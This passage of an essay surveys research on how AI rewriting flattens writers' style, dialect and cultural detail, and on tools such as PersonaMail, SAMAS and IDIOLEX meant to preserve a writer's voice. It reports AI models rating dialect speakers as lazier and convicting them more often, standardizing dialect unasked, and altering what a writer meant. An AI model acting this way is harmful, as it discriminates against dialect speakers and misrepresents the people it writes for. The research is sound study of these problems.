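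If tuning mainly sharpens a model's probabilities, much of the original variety should still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover it with *verbalized sampling*, which means asking the model for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The most typical answer to such a request is a varied list. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an embedding measure. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, so nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For poems, adding probabilities helped more (the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for many answers. With both methods, the variety had survived tuning, and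 Röttger's reranking depended on this too, since a program can only choose a milder draft if the model writes one.

### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Sharpening alone never changes which of two equally good responses a model is more likely to produce. This holds for whole responses, not single words, so sharpening could in principle make a stock phrase with one fixed form more common than a plain idea that people express in fifty different ways, each of them rare. But this effect seems unlikely to be large enough to put *tapestry* into almost a quarter of GPT-4o's texts.

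Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, provide better evidence that tuning adds a style of its own. They had base models and their tuned versions continue the same human-written openings, then measured the length of the word sequences each text shared with a huge collection of writing from before 2023. The tuned models' matches were shorter than the base models' in all five kinds of writing, from news to college essays, whereas they should have been longer if tuning simply favoured familiar text. Base models sometimes reproduce memorized passages, which may account for part of the gap.

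Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5 percent of the tuned texts and only 9.2 percent of the base texts. The gap shows how distinctive the tuned style is, but not that the base texts imitate people well, since companies build detectors mainly to catch chatbots. Anand and colleagues then computed the average difference between the internal activity of a tuned model and its base version, and removed that component while the tuned model was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of eleven models, which suggests that much of their style depended on that one component. The rate barely changed for two of the other models.

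Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning is responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity when it was trained on examples written by two other AI models, and only another 4 points in preference tuning. A second version lost 38 percent when it was trained on examples from more sources, and another 23 points in preference tuning. A third version, which skipped both stages and learned only by reinforcement, mostly on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, kept 93 percent.

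So raters' taste for the familiar can't be the only cause, because training on example answers can cause most of the loss of diversity before preference tuning begins. But the study measured meaning more than style, and the tuned models' vocabulary was often more varied, as in van Nuenen's rewrites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that concluded the opposite, that training on examples preserves diversity and preference tuning destroys it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on examples can even leave a model too varied, depending on the model and the data.

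Particular habits can also come from the examples used in tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) finds that em dash use varies widely between different companies' models, with Llama models producing none, and attributes this to decisions made during tuning.

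None of this fully explains why the shared style is formal, impersonal and upbeat. Raters may reward those qualities, companies may instruct raters to look for them, or the example answers may already have them. Reinhart and colleagues point out that outsiders can't determine the cause more precisely because companies don't publish how they tune their models.

### Similarity between companies

Jiang and colleagues also compared different models' answers to the same request and found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor for time.

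Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarities lack a proper baseline, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, and people might well compare time to a river too. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

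The models also keep styles of their own. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters, and four of the models lay further from the human reviewers than the other two did. An essay in Scientific American argues that chatbots have idiolects, as people do, and don't merely average their training data. Models can have distinct styles and still pull towards a common one, just as two people can both drift towards business English without sounding alike. Van Nuenen's three models moved in the same direction but by very different amounts.

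Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar data or train their models on one another's output. Olmo 3's tuning examples, for example, include answers by OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-R1 and a model from the Chinese Qwen family. A habit that began in one company's tuning can spread this way to models whose raters never rewarded it.

### An average of whom?

People often describe the common style as an average of human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that human writers differed more from one another than from any language model. This fits the description, since an average would be closer to most writers than they are to one another.

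The essays on self-driving cars fit the idea of a pull towards the average less well. When Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the embeddings of the students' drafts and the AI revisions, the revisions landed in a region with no human essays. That alone doesn't rule out a pull towards the average, because the middle of a group can be empty. The stronger evidence is that the essays all moved in roughly the same direction, whichever company's model did the editing. A pull towards the students' average would have moved essays on opposite sides of the map in opposite directions.

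Still, 86 students are a small sample, and the average of everything a model has read could fall well outside the range of their essays. Reinhart's results are harder to explain by averaging, because they cover several genres. A model that wrote everything in the average style of those genres would make fiction too dry and academic papers too chatty, but overall it would use participial clauses about as often as people do. GPT-4o used them five times as often. Base models may write much like an average person, but tuning moves them away from that average.

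### What a request leaves open

The last cause is the request. "Improve this" doesn't specify what counts as better, so the model makes the kind of improvement its tuning rewarded. Röttger and colleagues found that when a model had the writer's full paragraph, it changed readers' impressions by an average of 6.0 points if told to improve the text and 4.8 if told to rewrite it. The wording of the request therefore matters a little, but *rewrite* isn't a safe alternative. In van Nuenen's study, it changed style slightly more than *improve* did.

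Tuning is poorly suited to teaching a model that the better version may be the one that sounds more like the writer. A rater comparing two versions of a tenant's letter to Mr Hale can see which is clearer or more polite, but can't tell which sounds like the tenant, whom the rater has never met. Asking the writers would only partly solve this, since Röttger's writers knew their own voices and still mostly preferred the AI's version.

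## What normalization gives and takes from dialect and second-language speakers

Some writers have good reason to prefer the AI's version. People who speak a stigmatized variety of English face discrimination for it, and did long before chatbots. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) collects some of the evidence on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In mostly white areas, callers whose voices sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get an appointment to see a home. Listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy, and the speaker more criminal, when the alibi was given in the dialect instead of standard English.

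Mr Hale may likewise take *nowt* as a sign that he can safely ignore the tenant. A business letter might get the boiler fixed sooner, and Röttger's readers took AI-assisted writers for better-off native speakers. Angermeyer argued that a listener's prejudice about a witness's speech is not evidence of anything, and the same is true of a landlord's prejudice about a tenant's. If the dialect stops Mr Hale from taking in what the tenant says about the damp, a letter without it lets him consider the complaint more fairly. Second-language writers have a further reason to want help, because a wrong word can hide their meaning as well as invite prejudice.

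### Half a million job applicants

Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested whether better writing gets people hired. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people began to register on an online marketplace for freelance work. The researchers gave a random half of them a tool that underlined errors and suggested corrections in their profile, which serves as a résumé. Many never finished registering, so the main analysis covers 194,700 people. More than 80 percent of them lived outside the main English-speaking countries.

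In the first month, about 3.3 percent of applicants with the tool found work, compared with 3.1 percent of those without it, a relative increase of 8 percent (margin of error 3 to 13). Employers later rated the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 out of 10 with the tool and 8.835 without. If good writing had been a sign of ability that the tool let weaker workers fake, the ratings should have fallen. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. The ratings could miss a drop in quality, though, because only about one in fourteen hires in the group with the tool was additional, and those workers could have been somewhat worse without moving the average much.

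The tool did not close the hiring gap between native speakers and everyone else. It improved spelling more for applicants from outside the English-speaking countries, but their chance of being hired rose only from 2.6 to 2.9 percent, while the chance for applicants from English-speaking countries rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. The two groups may differ in many ways besides their English.

The tool also did less than a chatbot does. It proposed corrections one at a time and didn't change the length of résumés. It slightly increased what the researchers' software counts as style errors, mostly flowery phrasing, and applicants with more of those tended to do slightly better. The experiment is good evidence for correcting mistakes, but it doesn't show that employers want everyone to write the same way.

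Scientists who publish in a second language could gain in a similar way. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), scholars of World Englishes, the varieties of English that have developed around the world, agree that AI makes academic writing easier but worry about how much it standardizes the result. AI rewriting can hide where an author comes from. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a classifier to predict authors' first languages from older research abstracts. Its score fell from 0.73 to 0.46 after GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, and to 0.37 after a smaller model did, and it attributed more of the rewritten abstracts to Americans. This should help authors whose reviewers think less of foreign-sounding English, but the experiment involved no reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the papers would fare better.

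### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

AI writing tools can also supply content, and much of it is American. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o in grey.

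GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first when Indian participants wrote about food, and Christmas first when they wrote about festivals. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when both groups used AI. To find out which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted texts. The Indians' writing had shifted towards the Americans' natural style (*d* = 0.22) about twice as much as the Americans' writing had shifted towards theirs (*d* = 0.12), though both effects are small.

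The leave emails are the most informative, since nobody needs to mention a dish or a festival in one. A classifier could tell an Indian's email from an American's 83 percent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 percent when they had AI suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent. The 60 percent figure is imprecise because there were only 65 AI-assisted emails. Grammar correction doesn't explain the overall shift, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indians' errors.

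One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, honouring cows, lighting earthen lamps, and enjoying at least four days of firecrackers and sweets. Another, who wrote with AI, liked the festival's lights and sweets and called it a time of "happiness and warmth". These were different people, so we can't conclude that AI removed the goddess from anyone's essay. But the researchers saw the same loss of detail in essays about biryani. A writer without AI specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices", as an outsider might.

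With AI, Indian participants finished a text 35 percent faster and Americans 30 percent faster, a difference that chance could easily produce. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because the Americans' writing speed per accepted suggestion was higher. But dividing speed by the number of suggestions accepted gives a lower figure for people who accept many, and the Indians accepted more. A safer conclusion is that the Indians let the model write more of their text (53 percent, compared with 42 percent for the Americans) and saved about the same amount of time.

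*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that models erased 71.5 percent of the *pragmatic markers*, phrases that show politeness or deference, in several World Englishes. In its example, a model changes the Indian office phrase *Kindly revert back* to *Please respond*. The researchers object that this drops a signal of earnestness and rank. They are right about readers in India, but a reader in Ohio might think *revert* means to go back to an earlier version, and would be better off with *respond*.

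### How models treat dialect

Linguists use the term *standard language ideology* for the belief that one idealized variety of a language is correct and the others are inferior or deviant. Training on mostly standard text could be enough for a model to reproduce this ideology without holding any belief.

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about fifty informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted the distinctive features of each variety in the messages and checked how many reappeared in the replies. The replies kept 78 percent of the features of standard American English and 72 percent of those of standard British English, but only 16 percent for Indian English, 3 percent for Scottish and African American English, and 2 percent for Jamaican English. Native speakers of the eight other varieties rated the replies they got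 25 percent more demeaning and 15 percent more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties rated theirs.

Telling the model to match the sender's style made its replies more stereotyped. GPT-4's were more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's, although people found GPT-4 warmer and better at understanding them. A Nigerian participant was glad to get an answer that sounded like "people like me", but a Singaporean winced at the "super exaggerated Singlish". Annotators in *DialectLLM* (2026) thought a chatbot's replies should leave out as many as 90 percent of a dialect's catalogued features, depending on the dialect. Many people may therefore want replies that keep few of these features. A rewrite of the tenant's note differs from a reply because it goes out under the tenant's name.

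Models also judge people by their dialect. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the *matched guise* test, in which listeners hear two dialects and rate the speakers' traits. They gave twelve versions of five language models a tweet in African American English, or one in standard English, inside a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be". Then they compared how probable the model found words like *lazy* as the next word:

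$$\log\frac{P(\textit{lazy}\mid \text{dialect})}{P(\textit{lazy}\mid \text{standard})}$$

Language models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs and negative traits such as *lazy*, though nothing in the prompt mentioned race. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of the dialect's speakers and 62.1 percent of the others. Training on human feedback made the models speak well of African Americans when researchers asked about them directly, but had no clear effect on their associations with the dialect.

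Later studies found similar bias in newer models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found it in the adjectives and decisions of every model they tested. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets in African American English and standard versions of the same tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings generally grew when a model rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Some other versions of Llama did not show this pattern. Where it holds, an applicant who writes in dialect would do worst when an employer's software ranks candidates against each other.

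Models tend to shift toward the standard language when they continue or rewrite text in a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two possible continuations. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across thousands of tweets, the standard continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an opening in dialect. This is partly expected, because people spell standard English more uniformly. When the researchers asked the models directly which continuation fitted better, the results were mixed. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 60 percent of the time, while Gemma 3 picked the dialect one 63 percent of the time.

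Asking for a particular variety of English doesn't guarantee getting it. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT often uses American norms when the user has asked for standard British English, even though that variety is well documented. When a linguist asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, the result exaggerated the variety and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. Most of these tests used open or older models, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

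### Changing an accent during a call

Voice assistants already lead some people to soften their accents, according to research that Sourati and colleagues cite. Sanas, an American company, sells software that changes a call-centre worker's accent as they speak, for example by making a worker in India sound more American to someone in Ohio. Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre companies, said in 2025 that it was using the software with staff in India.

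Employers want callers to understand the worker the first time, which shortens calls and leaves customers happier. Workers could gain too, since callers can be vicious about an accent. The founders of Sanas, who have accent-changing software to sell, say they got the idea from a friend who suffered for his accent in a call-centre job in Nicaragua. The sociologist A. Aneesh, who worked in an Indian call centre for his research, objects that such software lets callers avoid the fact that they are dealing with another human being, to whom they have obligations. Other critics accuse Sanas of making workers sound white.

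The program changes the worker's speech less than the chatbot changed the tenant's note, because it keeps her words. Call centres have also trained staff to lose their accents for decades, and the software at least doesn't change how they speak after work. But the employer usually decides whether to turn it on, so a worker who wants customers to hear her own accent may have to accept the software or lose her job.

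### When everyone switches

A change that helps each speaker can still leave speakers as a group no better off. Van Inwegen and colleagues include a simple model of hiring that shows how, and some invented numbers bring it out. Suppose half of all applicants are skilled and worth $20 an hour to an employer, and the other half are worth $10. A skilled applicant with a polished résumé can show that skill and earns $20. Employers can't tell the remaining applicants apart, so they pay each of them the average value of that group. If a share *F* of the skilled applicants have polished résumés, the chance that someone without one is skilled is

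$$p = \frac{1-F}{2-F}$$

and that person earns $10 + 10p$ dollars.

| Skilled applicants who polish | Pay with polish | Pay without | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $20.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Half | $20.00 | $13.33 | $6.67 |
| 90% | $20.00 | $10.91 | $9.09 |

Suppose polish includes giving up one's dialect, and a skilled applicant values writing in her own way at $6 an hour. At first she keeps her dialect, because switching would raise her pay by only $5. Once half of the others have switched, she does too. Her skill has not changed, and average pay across all applicants is still $15, so the group has given up its dialect without raising its average pay. Someone who can't or won't switch now earns $10.91.

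In the model, the total pay to share out is fixed. If clearer résumés lead to better matches between people and jobs, that total could grow. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it compared applicants with and without the tool in the same market, and some of the extra hires may have come at other people's expense. Van Inwegen and colleagues expect this displacement to be small, since newcomers mostly compete with established workers.

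Two other effects could add to the pressure. Kondapally and colleagues found that software penalizes dialect more when standard English appears alongside it, so people who keep writing in dialect could lose more when their competitors switch. Sourati and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which people absorb the style of the models they use, making the dominant style even more dominant.

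But the pressure to standardize is much older than AI. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), a study of the speech of the city of Mainz, notes that discrimination and standardization from above already endanger most German dialects. People with money or schooling could always switch to the standard language, or pay an editor to do it for them. If a developer refused to standardize the tenant's note for the sake of Yorkshire speech, Mr Hale would be as prejudiced as before, and the family without heating would suffer for it. Foreignizing translation has the same flaw when readers enjoy the strangeness and the speaker is worse off for it.

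That seems to me a decisive reason not to refuse. — 

Easy access to AI help may also change what readers expect. A landlord who used to make allowances for a tenant's English may stop once anyone can produce a business letter in seconds. The people who judge the writing are best placed to relieve that pressure. Kondapally and colleagues tried to train one model to give the same scores to both versions of a tweet. The training narrowed the gap on some traits but widened it on others, so employers can't yet rely on such a fix.

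### Changes on request and changes by default

Some of the dispute is about changes that nobody asked for. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other work in which speakers wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect. Agarwal and colleagues note that major browsers now turn on writing suggestions by default and give users no way to tell the model about their culture. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* recommends that developers preserve a writer's variety unless the writer opts out. Under that rule, the tenant who asked for something more professional would have little reason to object to losing *nowt*, while a neighbour who only wanted a spelling check would keep it.

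The rule would settle many cases with little effort, but it is harder to apply to second-language writers. *The damp in back bedroom* is good Yorkshire English when the tenant writes it, but from a Polish learner it may be a slip, and the learner would probably want the missing *the* added. So a system has to ask the writer or have some information about them.

Asking a model to preserve a variety can also fail. Adding this request to the prompt reduced the erasure of markers in World Englishes by 29 percent, so most of the loss remained. Someone other than the speaker may also decide how the speaker sounds, as when an employer changes its workers' accents.

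The collective problem remains even when people ask for the change. Suppose an applicant asks to have her dialect changed to standard English after half of the other applicants have done so. Her request is a good reason to help her, but poor evidence that she didn't mind giving up her dialect. A developer who counts such requests and concludes that users prefer standard English would be partly measuring the disadvantages they face when they write any other way.

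Someone who asks for standard English isn't asking for a different message. The request allows a chatbot to replace *nowt* with *nothing*, but not to turn a refusal to pay into *may have to withhold rent*. A fairer hearing from Mr Hale does the tenant little good if the chatbot has already weakened the refusal.

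## Methods for keeping a person's voice

A developer who wants a chatbot to keep the tenant's refusal intact can restrict what the model changes, show it how the tenant writes, train it differently, or have the tenant correct the result. Simply asking the model to preserve the author's voice isn't enough, since Van Nuenen's instruction to do so removed only about a third of the change in style.

### Limiting the edit

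The software around a chatbot can compare the original with the revision word by word and mark every difference. The writer can then accept or reject each change, as users of the tool in van Inwegen's hiring experiment could. The comparison needs only the two texts, not the model's description of its own edits, so it shows a deleted *perhaps* even when the user asked only about grammar.

Having a tool correct only mistakes fails to keep a person's voice when the tool treats the writer's habits as mistakes. In a study by Baumler and colleagues, participants edited AI drafts of personal messages. One participant added a wish for "anotjer year of adventures" and left out the space after two commas, as they had after all six commas in the texts they wrote unaided. In a style embedding, the added lines raised the message's cosine similarity to the person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the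 researchers corrected the slips, the similarity fell to 0.70, so proofreading would have undone almost half of the gain. Hardly anyone would want to keep the misspelling, but the person's friends might well recognize the missing spaces as part of how they write.

Marked changes protect a writer only if the writer reads them, and a writer who sees forty marks on a page may be tempted to click "accept all". The method is no use for translation, because every word has to change.

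### Showing the model how someone writes

A model needs evidence of how a person writes to compose new sentences in their style, and a few notes don't provide it. Baumler and colleagues found that drafts based on one participant's notes resembled each other in style no more than drafts based on different people's notes. A user who wants a draft in their own style therefore has to supply samples of their writing, such as old letters, and ask the model to imitate them. The model can pick up sentence length and favourite greetings this way, but a handful of letters contains only some of a person's habits, mostly from one register. For example, a tenant's messages to a sister don't show how the tenant writes to a landlord.

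Famous authors should be easy for a model to imitate, since its training data probably includes their books and much criticism of them. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reproduced the conspicuous features of literary styles but struggled with the less obvious styles of everyday writers. Its experiment began with 96 short texts by Stéphane Tufféry, which tell the story of one Paris bus journey in many styles. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each text in the manner of Marcel Proust, Louis-Ferdinand Céline and Marguerite Yourcenar. The prompt named the author and a book but included no sample of the author's writing.

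The researchers scored the imitations in three ways. They trained one classifier on sequences of three to five letters in the authors' real books and another on function words, then counted how often each assigned an imitation to the intended author. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For the third, less direct measure, they examined how closely the spread of the texts in embedding space followed features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of names, and whether the imitations showed the same pattern as the author's own work. The table gives the best model on each measure.

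| Author | Letter sequences | Function words | Embedding pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proust | Mistral (84%) | Mistral (60%) | Mistral |
| Céline | Mistral and Gemini (81%) | Mistral (65%) | GPT-4o |
| Yourcenar | Gemini (74%) | GPT-4o (85%) | GPT-4o |

The measures agree only for Proust. GPT-4o was the worst imitator of Céline on letter sequences, at 54 percent, but the best by the embedding pattern.

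None of the three measures is conclusive. The letter classifier recognized 97 percent of unseen extracts from the real books but only 66 percent of the imitations. Some of that drop may come from the subject, since Proust's novel and Yourcenar's novel about a Roman emperor contain names and words that a story about a bus journey doesn't. The function-word classifier assigned 85 percent of GPT-4o's Yourcenar imitations to Yourcenar but only 26 percent of its Proust imitations to Proust. GPT-4o may have written similar balanced prose for every author, which would resemble Yourcenar's because hers is also balanced. The embedding correlations were weak, at most 0.21 even for the real authors. All three models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a developer who tests a newer model will still have to decide which features of a style matter.

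### A profile built from corrections

A system can learn from its user's edits instead of asking for writing samples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe one such email program in *PersonaMail*. One person they interviewed beforehand had to replace the chatbot's "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting in every email.

A PersonaMail user first states what the email is for, then answers questions in a panel about things such as how well the two people know each other, who has more power, and which feelings the writer wants to avoid provoking. Yao and colleagues took these factors from a review of 97 papers. The model writes a draft, and the program divides it into functional parts, such as the greeting, the reason and the closing. Each part has labels describing its approach, and changing a label rewrites the parts it affects. The tenant could change the label on the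 refusal from tentative to firm without altering the sentence about the cough.

When the user rewrites a passage by hand, the program prompts for the reason and saves a record of it with the old text, the new text, the recipient and the occasion. The Quick Fix button later searches these records and offers a similar change. One participant's record was about thanking a supervisor briefly without flattery. The user can also save a set of answers from the panel and reuse it for similar recipients.

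Sixteen people compared PersonaMail with the ordinary routine of drafting in a Gemini chat window and editing in Gmail. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 and Gemini's 4.31. They rated their finished emails 6.94 with PersonaMail and 6.12 with the ordinary routine. Answering the panel took about ten minutes at first, compared with six for writing an ordinary prompt. By the second and third emails, though, the whole process averaged just under nine minutes, compared with over fifteen for the ordinary routine, and Quick Fix handled a third of the revisions.

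These results probably overstate how well the program works. Everyone used the ordinary routine first, so they had already practiced when they tried PersonaMail. The later emails dealt with situations like the first one, which made the saved answers fit unusually well. Participants also rated the quality of their own emails, and nobody compared the emails with the participants' unaided writing or showed them to a recipient. The program mostly learns stance and register, such as how firm, grateful or formal to be. That could preserve the tenant's refusal, but it is less clear that it would preserve *nowt* unless the tenant had already put the word back once and explained why.

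### Steering by a measure of style

A developer can also compute a measure of style and let it control the system. For literary translation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAMAS*, measure the rhythm of the source text and choose a procedure to suit it. Their program replaces each word with its length, so that *Boiler's been off since Tuesday* becomes 7, 4, 3, 5, 7. A wavelet transform, a method from signal processing, then splits this sequence into 16 bands, from slow changes over long stretches of text to quick changes between neighbouring words. The share of the signal's energy in band $j$ is

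$$E_j = \frac{\sum_n |c_{j,n}|^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{16}\sum_m |c_{k,m}|^2},$$

where $c_{j,n}$ is the strength of that band's pattern at point $n$. The program also computes an entropy, which is higher when the energy is more disordered.

If the four slowest bands hold more than 60 percent of the energy and the entropy is above 0.85, the program treats the passage as similar to William Faulkner's prose. It then gives one language model a series of prompts about sentence structure, metaphor, the translation itself and consistency, in that order. It treats all other passages as similar to Ernest Hemingway's prose and uses a shorter series that includes a prompt about rhythm. Wu and colleagues chose these two thresholds because they best separated 200 passages by the two novelists.

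In side-by-side comparisons of stylistic fidelity, human judges consistently preferred SAMAS's translations to those of five other systems, including GPT-5 on its own. The other results cover general quality on standard test sets and suggest that measuring style contributed little. With a large Qwen model, SAMAS raised an automatic quality score for translation out of English from 84.17 to 96.78. But the score was already 95.86 when SAMAS used the Hemingway procedure for everything, so nearly all of the gain came from having several steps.

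The measure is also too coarse to represent a voice. *Nowt* and *none* both have four letters, so swapping them doesn't change the measurement. A novelist who resembles neither Faulkner nor Hemingway still gets one of their two procedures. The program also measures the rhythm of the source but doesn't check whether the translation has kept it.

Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, use a measure of style earlier, in training. They first built a style embedding from Reddit comments in Arabic and Spanish. Training pulled sentences closest together if they came from the same comment, less close if they shared only an author, and less again if they shared only a regional community. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on Arabic dialects with this loss, which training tries to make small:

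$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h, e)\bigr)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next word. In the second, $e$ is the style embedding of the human-written answer and $h$ is the model's internal state, converted into the same space. The second term is zero when $e$ and $h$ point in the same direction. The researchers set α, the weight on style, to 0.5.

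For Moroccan Arabic, one model's score for using the dialect rose from 0.26 to 0.49 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.54 with the style term. Its translation score also rose, from 30.7 to 31.8 and then 33.2. For Syrian Arabic, the style term made both scores slightly worse. So most of the improvement came from training on dialect, and the style term usually added a little. Another team, using a different method, reached a dialect score of 0.70 for Moroccan but a translation score of 4.6, so a system can evidently produce strongly Moroccan text and still translate badly.

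This method suits a community's dialect more than one person's habits. In a test on single Spanish sentences, classifiers built on the embedding identified the author 31 to 38 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the best simpler method. Training on a style embedding also reproduces the embedding's errors. Baumler and colleagues tested whether AI drafts were closer to the natural style of white participants than to that of other participants who wanted their ethnicity to show. They found a large effect in that direction with one embedding model (*d* = 1.08) and an effect in the opposite direction with another (*d* = −0.54). The groups had only 10 and 23 people, but a developer who had trained on only one of these models would not have discovered the disagreement.

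### Editing the draft by hand

All these methods are meant to get the voice right before the person sees the text. Baumler and colleagues tested whether people can restore their voice afterwards by editing. They recruited 100 fluent English speakers online and analysed data from the 81 who finished and had edited at least one draft. Each participant chose six kinds of text in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote two of the texts unaided. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from their notes, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

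To choose a way to measure the results, the researchers tested six style embeddings on the unaided texts. The test was to match one text to the same person's other text among 81 candidates. LUAR did best, ranking the right text first 45 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing, and in the top eight 83 percent of the time. LUAR therefore captures real information about individuals, though its first choice was wrong more than half the time. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity of each draft, before and after editing, to the participant's unaided writing and to AI-written texts. They report effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

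| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's own writing, after editing compared with before | +0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's own writing compared with AI text | −1.43 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited compared with unaided | +1.42 |
| Similarity between different people's texts, edited compared with AI drafts | −0.69 |
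| Felt to be in the person's own style, edited compared with unaided | +0.01 |

Where style mattered most to participants, editing raised the average similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were also closer to the editor's own unaided writing than to other people's unaided writing, but they were closer still to other people's *edited* texts (*g* = 1.14). Participants differed in what they changed, and the parts they left alone kept the features that all the model's drafts shared.

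Participants mostly changed what they could easily notice. They used five times as many contractions as the drafts and removed 23 percent of the 254 em dashes, but they seldom deleted words such as *exploring* and *guiding*, which the model used far more than they did. One participant switched an apology letter to British spelling and added regret for "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant to put it mildly!" The letter's score on Pangram, an AI detector, fell by 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another participant changed *My love* to *My soon to be husband* in a set of vows and made a few other small edits. The edited vows were slightly less like the writer's own style than the draft was.

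Yet participants felt that their edited texts represented them as well as the ones they had written alone. They may have overlooked the remaining AI habits, or they may have been right, if LUAR counts features that people don't regard as part of their voice. Participants' ratings and LUAR's scores correlated at only 0.24, which fits both explanations.

The comparison with AI text (−1.43) is probably too harsh, because participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks, and a person's apology will differ somewhat from their wedding vows. This matters less for the finding that different people's texts became more alike, because that finding doesn't depend on matching anyone to their own writing. The best judge would be a friend or spouse, but no recipient saw these texts, and participants had filled them with invented details at the researchers' request.

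Ordinary users would probably recover less of their style than these participants, who were told to make the text sound like them. The analysis also left out people who never edited. Röttger's writers, who were free to accept the AI paragraphs unchanged, edited fewer than a quarter of them. Even professional editors have trouble restoring what a draft has flattened, as Castaldo's literary translators did with emotion.

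### The sound of a voice and its words

Software can now carry some of the sound of a speaker's voice into another language. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* (June 2026), the company's speech translator preserves a speaker's "intonation, pacing and pitch" in more than 70 languages. It translates continuously, a few seconds behind the speaker, balancing the benefit of hearing more context against the need to keep up. The taxi company Grab is testing it for calls between drivers and travellers.

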